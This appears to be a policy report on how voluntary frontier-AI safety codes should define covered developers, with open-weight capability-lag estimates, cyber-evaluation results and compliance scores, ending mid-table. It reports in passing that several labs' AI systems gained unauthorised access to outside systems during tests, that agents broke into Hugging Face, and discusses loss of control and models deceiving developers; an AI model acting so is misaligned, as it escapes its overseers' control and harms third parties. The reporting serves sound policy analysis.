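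The figure was partly a political compromise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that lawmakers raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. If a frontier developer has $60 million in revenue in 2026 and its revenue doubles every year, it would become a large developer in 2028 under the $100 million threshold, but not until 2031 under the $500 million threshold.

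A high threshold can also raise costs for the companies above it. In Illinois, large developers share the cost of administering the law, so each pays more if there are fewer of them.

### Research spending, and covering companies instead of models

A threshold based on research spending would cover a rich laboratory that has no customers. Ball, a policy researcher, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, suggest one as part of a broader argument that regulation should cover companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work towards broadly capable models counts, so a bank's research on fraud detection would not. They call the wording illustrative and say that lawmakers could choose another figure or count only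 spending on computing power. Their figure is a tenth of the $10 billion threshold in the proposal for mandatory audits described earlier.

They argue that some of the worst risks come from how a company operates, which a rule about models would not cover. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method that a developer failed to protect. A developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for example if one can carry out long tasks unaided and a much weaker one has learned unpublished facts about biological weapons. A rule that requires examining only the stronger model would miss the weaker one's contribution.

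Ball and Ramakrishnan draw their main analogy from American financial regulation. Regulators supervise many financial companies as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators approve medicines one by one, because what a manufacturer does later rarely makes a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models after release and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

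Covering the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. If each new model requires a report, somebody has to decide when a change is large enough to count as one. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous new abilities in whatever it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

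Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the group of frontier companies to change more slowly than the technology, so lawmakers would have to revise the rule less often. They counted five to ten of these companies in the United States in 2025. Regulators could concentrate their limited expertise on this small group, and start-ups would have no compliance costs.

One objection is that a company could split its research among several legal entities, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be easy to notice in so small an industry. Their reply is convincing for a law, but the organisers of a voluntary code have no court to investigate a company's structure.

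Ball and Ramakrishnan have more difficulty with the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far below the threshold. Lawmakers could write another company-based rule if only a manageable number of those companies had such an ability. If many did, governments might have to restrict who could possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They recommend investing heavily in society's defences, but admit they have no "very good answer" to how governments should regulate the models behind the frontier. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because new dangers would continue to appear at those companies first.

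Measuring the spending is also harder than their sample wording implies. Companies may not report AI research separately from other research, and private companies may publish no accounts. An engineer who improves a chatbot might be doing research or ordinary product work, and a company close to the threshold would have a reason to call it product work. Spending also doesn't show what a company has achieved, since one company can waste $2 billion on a poor model while a more efficient rival builds a better one for $500 million.

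Lawmakers can combine spending with other tests. A Michigan bill, which was still at an early stage when CSIS reviewed it, would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for a model and, over the previous 12 months, more than $100 million across its models. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind. DeepSeek reportedly made that model for only $6 million but had apparently spent much more on the work leading up to it.

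Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a compromise in which training one large model brings a company into a scheme that covers its wider activities. California's law, which the governor signed less than three months after they published, works partly in this way. A large developer's framework must cover internal governance, security and the company's internal use of models, as well as the models it releases. But the framework applies only to the developer's frontier models, so it could still miss the weaker model with knowledge of biological weapons.

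Whether a voluntary code should define its coverage by company or by model depends on the promises in it. The White House accord of 2026 calls for an internal team and a board committee at each company, and these make sense only for a company as a whole. The Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high needs a rule that identifies the model.

### Measured capability

Capability is the only one of the five tests that measures danger directly. An evaluator might test whether a model can break into a protected computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. The result doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, so the test still works when training becomes more efficient or a small company distils a strong model.

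None of the three state laws uses such tests to decide whom to cover. They cover large developers based on compute and revenue, then require them to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The EU comes closer, because its definition of systemic risk is based partly on capability.

Besides the risk that developers may avoid testing or deliberately test badly, Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a problem of timing. Dangerous abilities and tendencies are likely to develop during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a rule that covers only finished models might apply too late to protect an unfinished one from theft. Experts also disagree about which behaviours count as dangerous. If a model deceives its developers in an artificial experiment, some will treat that as a warning and others as a product of the experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a rule should help settle such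 questions, so it should be able to apply before they are settled.

A model that fails a test in one minute might pass it in an hour, or with access to a search engine. The rule therefore has to specify how much time and which tools the evaluator gives the model. If it allows too little time or too few tools, evaluators will mistake dangerous models for harmless ones. The test conditions will also need updating as people find better ways to use the same model.

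### Role in the supply chain

A company can affect safety without training a model. Cloud companies rent out the computing power for training, chipmakers supply the hardware, and sites like Hugging Face distribute the trained models. A rule based on role sorts companies by what they do and gives each group suitable duties. The 2026 Paris Call takes this approach by addressing every actor according to its role.

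California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on developers, auditors and the operators of large computing clusters. The operators would have had to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Toner and Fist had considered a lighter version in which cloud companies identified only the largest users of computing power and asked how they planned to use it. Such checks could reveal a developer that nobody had thought to invite to sign a code.

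Lawmakers have since moved away from this idea. According to CSIS, SB 53 and the RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, while Illinois also places some on auditors. The EU places light transparency duties on companies that fine-tune other developers' models.

Roles are usually easy to identify from contracts and products, although one company can have several, as Google does when it both trains models and rents out computing power. A developer that wanted to avoid notice could split its training among several cloud companies, so that none of them saw an unusually large customer. Toner and Fist also warned that heavy obligations might drive developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be harder to monitor.

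In voluntary codes, a company's role is most useful for deciding what it should promise, since uniform commitments have suited some signatories poorly. A company that only rents out computing power cannot test a model it has no access to, but it can check its customers and protect the models stored on its machines.

### Four invented firms

The differences between the rules become clearer when they are applied to particular companies.

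- A large laboratory has $20 billion in revenue, spends $15 billion a year on AI research and has trained a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model.
- A start-up with $60 million in revenue spends $400 million a year, mostly its investors' money, and has trained a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model.
- Another start-up has $5 million in revenue, spends $20 million and has published an open-weight model, which it distilled from a stronger one using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
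- A cloud company has $30 billion in revenue and trains no frontier model, but rents computing power to the first start-up.

Suppose that careful tests would find all three developers' models capable of giving dangerous help with biological weapons.

| Rule | Large laboratory | Start-up with the 2 × 10²⁶ model | Start-up with the distilled model | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption: above 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
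| State laws, basic duties: above 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| State laws, heavier duties: also above $500 million in revenue | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Revenue alone: above $500 million | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Research spending: above $1 billion | Covered | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Capability: dangerous test result | Covered | Covered | Covered, if somebody tests the model | Missed |
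| Role: rents out computing power for large training runs | Missed | Missed | Missed | Covered |

Almost any rule covers the large laboratory. The start-up with the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model is covered by rules based on computing power but not by those based on money. California would require it to publish the languages its model supports, but not an assessment of whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Illinois would not require it to have an auditor.

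Only a capability test covers the start-up with the distilled model. The EU's basic duties would apply to the start-up in principle, since its model is well above 10²³ FLOP, but those duties concern documentation and copyright. If the AI Office learned of the danger, it could designate the model as posing systemic risk, but by then people might already have downloaded it.

A revenue rule covers the cloud company only because it is large. The company has no frontier model to test, and most of the duties in a developers' code would not apply to it. The role rule gives it something useful to do. If it checked its biggest customers, it would also learn about the start-up that had trained a large model on its machines, but probably not about the one that had distilled a small model elsewhere.

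No single rule covers all four, so organisers would have to combine several. Toner and Fist describe two ways to do this. Organisers can set a high compute threshold and add further tests to bring in other models, as the EU does with designation, or they can cover a wide group and exempt developers that show they don't need the duties. The second method would require the start-up with the distilled model to show that its model was harmless, but it would also require this of many developers whose models pose no danger. A quick standard test would make that burden manageable.

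### How the definitions can change

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In that law, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

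California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust the coverage rule by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power in the same round of concessions that raised the revenue threshold. Starting in January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency will publish a yearly report that may recommend updates.

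New York has given its Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU has the most flexible arrangement because the AI Office can designate individual models and the AI Act allows the European Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law.

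The organisers of a voluntary code can change the threshold without a legislature, but they need the signatories' agreement, and companies that a change would burden may refuse. The organisers could ask signatories to agree at the start that a technical panel will review the threshold every six months and may move it within agreed limits. A company could still leave after a change it disliked, but it would have to do so publicly.

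## How much of the risk lies outside the leading firms

The number of developers a code needs to cover depends on how soon others can build models as dangerous as the leaders'. A code for six companies covers most of the danger for a long time if the others trail by five years, but if they trail by five months, it begins to miss some of the danger within half a year of each advance.

Most estimates of this lag compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight ones. Outsiders can test open-weight models more easily, and these models matter most for misuse because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The best open-weight models come from a few well-funded companies, mostly Chinese. A start-up with thirty employees that trains its own model is probably much further behind.

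### Estimates of the lag

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since then.

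The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly". The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of those calculations. When they instead required its main score to be higher than the older model's, the average lag rose to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

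Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their strongest models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often rent open-weight models from outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

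The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber abilities alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on longer attacks on simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then compared the models' release dates with those of closed models that had similar results. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

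AISI ran fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the network results as weaker evidence. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, which may make them look slightly weaker than they are. Its results don't cover other abilities, such as biology.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, chosen before it saw the results. Its method, taken from the design of school exams, estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). On three sets of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent,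 slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for cyber abilities than for abilities overall. The table compares the estimates for the two models.

| Model | Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
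| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own figures | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | AISI, 32-step network attack | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
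| | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| | AISI, 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Later figures are nearer the top of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October on cyber abilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap widened after July, but there is also little sign that it is closing steadily. A lag of four to eight months fits most of the independent evidence, and Epoch AI's four-month average is at the low end.

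### Which risks the lag applies to

The serious incidents of 2026 suggest that the risk lies mainly with the leading firms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

However, the count is biased because these companies test and disclose more, and outsiders watch them more closely. If an incident at any other developer had only a one-in-fifty chance of becoming public, thirty could have happened during the year and there would still be about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that none became public. So while the known incidents are good evidence that the leaders' systems can be dangerous, they are only weak evidence that other developers' systems are safe.

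Some dangers are likely to appear at the leading firms first. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. This becomes more likely as systems get better at planning and at getting around restrictions, and it can happen inside a company before any release, so the first serious case would probably involve a model that no other developer could yet match. A six-month lag gives other developers time to learn from the leaders' mistakes, provided the leaders disclose them.

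Theft is also mainly a problem for the leaders, since a thief has most to gain from the strongest model. A successful theft would eliminate the lag for whoever received the stolen parameters. All the estimates above therefore depend on the leaders' security holding, and security commitments from a few firms help protect the time everyone else has to prepare.

The danger of misuse grows as a harmful ability becomes more widely available. Once an open-weight model has that ability, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. As supporters of universal coverage argue, this means the least careful developer matters most.

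The safeguards on open-weight models are often weak even before anyone removes them. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, and the model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models that CAISI tested. A model can therefore pose a greater risk of misuse than one whose capabilities are several months ahead.

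A model that trails the leading ones can also do real damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Some people argue that open-weight models help defenders enough to make up for this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can. His point seems strongest for organisations that are slow to update their software. Unlike Hugging Face,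 most potential victims don't have engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack.

### When duties start too late

Suppose the leading firms build models with a dangerous cyber ability in month 0. A developer outside the code builds one in month 4, but its duties don't start until month 12. For those eight months, the developer can offer the model to anyone without having promised to test it or guard against misuse. The length of this gap is the month in which duties start minus the month in which the developer reaches the ability, or zero if the duties start first.

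| Duties start in | Gap if the lag is 2 months | Gap if the lag is 4 months | Gap if the lag is 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 10 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Month 6 | 4 months | 2 months | None |
| Month 3 | 1 month | None | None |

For an open-weight model, these figures understate the problem, because nobody can recall parameters that the developer published in month 4.

Organisers who plan around an average lag will also be late for some abilities. If other developers take 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 months to match five abilities, the average is four months. Duties that start in month 4 would come three months late for the ability that spread fastest and two months late for the next, and those two might be the dangerous ones.

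Abilities spread unevenly, even within cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the most capable models at exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. In 41 tasks, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had completed it before, and the best of those succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

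An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full attempt by GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 22 would cost about $1,000, though Kimi K3 may cost more to run. Failed attempts on a real network might alert its defenders, which the simulation doesn't account for. Even so, an average score can make a model seem safely behind when it already succeeds in some attempts.

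Bringing the start date forward to month 4 would close the gap in the example, but organisers would have to guess the lag correctly. They could instead link the start date to the leaders' progress. Leading signatories would announce when one of their models reached an agreed danger level, and developers not far behind would have three months to put safeguards in place. Their duties would start in month 3, before their own models reached that level. If a developer caught up faster than expected, a promise to run a quick test before publishing any model parameters would provide some protection.

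This plan would work only if the trailing developers had already signed and the leaders tested their models promptly. The plan would also give defenders a clear warning, and AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag of four to seven months applied to those jumps, open-weight models would match them between August and November. AISI cautioned that its results could not be used to predict this, and Kimi K3's failures in July suggest that some of the new abilities were taking longer to spread.

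The rules also have to reach the right developers. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, although investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. If its revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it will not pass the $500 million threshold in the American state laws until 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the American and the EU compute thresholds. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web says it reportedly does not cover open models yet.

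### Chinese developers and their own commitments

Since the strongest open-weight models in these tests came from China, extending a code to every American start-up would leave much of the misuse risk unaddressed. The organisers of the Seoul commitments saw this problem and approached several Chinese companies before the 2024 summit, but only Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) signed there, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

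In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024), an industry group guided by China's industry ministry, organised the commitments. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was not among these first signatories.

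Singer found the Chinese text very similar to the Seoul commitments, with some identical wording, so he thinks its drafters drew directly on them. In both, companies promise to test their models by attacking them, disclose the models' abilities and limits, and assign responsibility for safety within the company. The differences between the texts matter more for severe risks.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
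|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Signatories' frontier models | AI models in general, with some tests aimed at large models |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which each company defines |
| If a company cannot control the risk | It will not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop |
| Open-source releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |
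| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Encryption, access controls, protection against tampering with training data, regular security tests |
| Priorities for testing | Severe risks | Reliability in general and in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |

The largest weakness of the Chinese commitments is that they lack a promise to stop. Singer suggests that China wanted AI to boost its economy and may have seen firm limits as too restrictive. But the Chinese commitments are better suited to developers that trail the frontier. Z.ai could argue that the Seoul commitments don't apply to GLM-5.2, which was several months behind the frontier. It couldn't make that argument under the Chinese commitments, which also deal directly with open-source releases.

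Singer thought the alliance's backing could make the commitments a forerunner of regulation. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance produced recommendations and a voluntary pledge that later formed a basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary commitment in China can also carry more weight than one elsewhere, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities.

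Progress since then has been mixed. Companies restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek did not take part, though that alone doesn't show that it had abandoned its original promise. AI Frontiers also reported that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks at the same time. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list apparently from early 2025, shows that two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, had joined the Seoul commitments, but that neither they nor Zhipu had published the safety framework that signatories promised.

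By 2026 Chinese researchers were monitoring these risks more closely. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in July. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese regulators still focused on information security and politically sensitive content, and paid less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The government also used the 2026 conference to promote WAICO, a new international body based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding signatories include no major Western democracy.

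Asia Society expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support from Chinese officials, and thinks joint work against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks has better prospects. The lag matters most for these misuse risks. In an agreement limited to them, Chinese and Western developers could commit to running the same misuse tests before publishing a model's parameters, without first settling how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

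## How well early and later signatories have kept their commitments

Extending a code to more developers helps only if the new signatories keep their promises. The White House commitments of 2023 are the best test of this, because companies joined in three rounds and made almost the same eight promises each time. The Seoul commitments are a simpler test, because every signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025.

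### The scores for the White House commitments

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 White House signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company attacks its own models to find weaknesses or pays outsiders who report flaws. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described.

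Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 per cent), and the whole group settled the rest. Two people who each answered yes at random 53 per cent of the time would agree on about half, so this rate is less impressive than it sounds. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had committed to "protecting children" without saying what that involved.

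The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Even OpenAI missed five indicators, including one for reporting its model's limitations.

| Group | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First round, July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Second round, September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Third round, July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
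| All other signatories | 10 | 40.7% |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for frontier AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six are all the first-round signatories except Inflection AI, so the table's two comparisons are nearly the same. Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, below the second-round average, which suggests that signing early mattered less than being an established frontier developer. But Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, since Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

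Companies scored lowest on protecting model parameters from theft, for which the paper gives an average of 17 per cent in its abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero but which has full marks in the table of scores. If zero is correct, the average is 17 per cent and the second round's overall average falls from 44.6 to 43.3 per cent, which hardly changes the gap between the rounds.

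A signatory can score low without breaking a promise, because the commitments did not cover every model. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then released, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, regardless of which text the company had signed. Inflection got no points for red-teaming its models, but the July text it had signed required this only for sufficiently powerful models, and Inflection may never have had one. The second-round companies had less excuse, because their text applied to each company's next advance, even if the company was far behind the industry.

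### Why the second round scored lower

The gap between the rounds varies widely from one commitment to another. The next table averages the company scores in the paper by round.

| Commitment | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Sharing information about risks | 75% | 38% |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 57% | 21% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% |
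| Protecting model parameters | 38% | 13%, or 0% if Palantir scores zero |
| Public reporting | 76% | 61% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 97% |

Timing explains very little of the difference between the first two groups' scores. The first group signed less than two months before the second, and both had more than 15 months to act before they were scored. Apple had only five months, so its score is harder to judge.

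A lack of money cannot explain most of the gap in scores either. Apple, Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce and Adobe are all large and rich, yet they scored between 13 and 53 per cent. Anthropic was much smaller than any of them and scored 80 per cent. Money may still have mattered for a start-up such as Stability AI, which scored 37 per cent.

A more serious possibility is that the scores reflect how much companies disclose. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its other promises privately and score zero. It might have a good reason to withhold details, because a full account of how it protects its model parameters could help someone steal them.

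But the second-round companies were only 15 points behind on public reporting, where they should have done especially badly if they had simply been more secretive. They were furthest behind on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. A company has to advertise rewards for finding flaws, or nobody will claim them, so silence probably means that no such offer existed. Salesforce ran a reward programme but got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

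A developer's openness also isn't closely related to its size. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their main models, including Google, OpenAI and the far smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. Anthropic, xAI and Mistral did not submit reports, and the Stanford researchers compiled reports for them.

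Some of the commitments didn't suit the companies that signed them. A company that mostly builds products on other developers' models has few valuable parameters of its own to protect, so it will get a low score for security even if it has neglected nothing. Poor fit can also raise a score. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9 per cent.

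Without these two commitments, the gap between the rounds is slightly wider, with the first averaging 68 per cent and the second 40 per cent. Poor fit may still explain some of the difference on other commitments. A company that adapts someone else's model might reasonably leave tests for biological weapons to the original developer, and the scores don't show whether it did so or neglected the tests.

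Selection probably explains more. The White House started with the most prominent developers, and some of them already did part of what they promised. OpenAI, for instance, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the commitments. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. They didn't score the companies as they were before July 2023, or any company that never signed, so their results don't measure how much signing changed companies' behavior.

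Frontier Model Forum members scored higher partly because membership helped them earn points on two of the 30 indicators, which concern sharing information with other companies and belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without these two indicators, the gap between members and other companies falls from 34 points to about 30. The Forum has also published technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Membership may improve compliance, or the Forum may attract companies that would have complied anyway.

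If selection and fit are the main causes, the second round is weak evidence that later signatories are less trustworthy, and stronger evidence that organisers can't expect a design software company or a data company to behave like OpenAI just because it signed the same text.

### Promises that match a company's role

Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain. They cite a separate set of White House commitments from 2024, on sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent, where Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

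Tailoring the commitments would also make it easier to tell whether later signatories had kept their word. Under the 2023 text, a company that builds on other developers' models may score zero for protecting parameters only because it has no valuable parameters to protect. If it had instead promised to report flaws to the original developer and leave that developer's safeguards switched on, a zero would mean it had failed to do something it could have done.

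The researchers also want each commitment to specify what counts as keeping it, and companies to report publicly on each one, for example six months after signing. Several companies have published accounts of how they met the 2023 commitments, but these can give the company too much credit. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, while the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what a company makes public. Anthropic has a web page that lists what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments, which makes its claims easier to check, though they are still self-reported.

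The researchers' scoring was lenient in places. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements letting the institute test their models.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

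By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR.

| Status in December 2025 | Original signatories (May 2024) | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
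| Published nothing that METR counted | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing rules for managing AI without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had kept the promise, as had two of the four that joined later. The later group is too small for that difference to mean much.

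The leading firms did better than the rest. All six Frontier Model Forum members in Wang and colleagues' comparison published a framework. But small companies can write one too. Magic, a start-up that builds models for programming, published a framework, while IBM and Samsung, which have far more staff, did not. Companies also seem to have felt less pressure to publish once the deadline had passed. Nvidia was the only company newly listed as having published a framework between METR's earlier list, from about the time of the deadline, and its December list.

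A signatory can publish a framework without making the promises that the Seoul text requires, which are to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks on these points.

| Company | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
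|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with all three elements. Five are large American developers or their close partners, and the sixth is G42, from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. These harms matter to the businesses that buy its models, but the Seoul text was mainly about catastrophic risks.

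Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no published framework on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral's failure is more surprising because it has also signed the EU's code, which requires a safety framework from any signatory whose model poses systemic risk. The index doesn't cover four other companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute.

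### A current index of nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. On its scale, an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2.

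| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | Signed, framework published |
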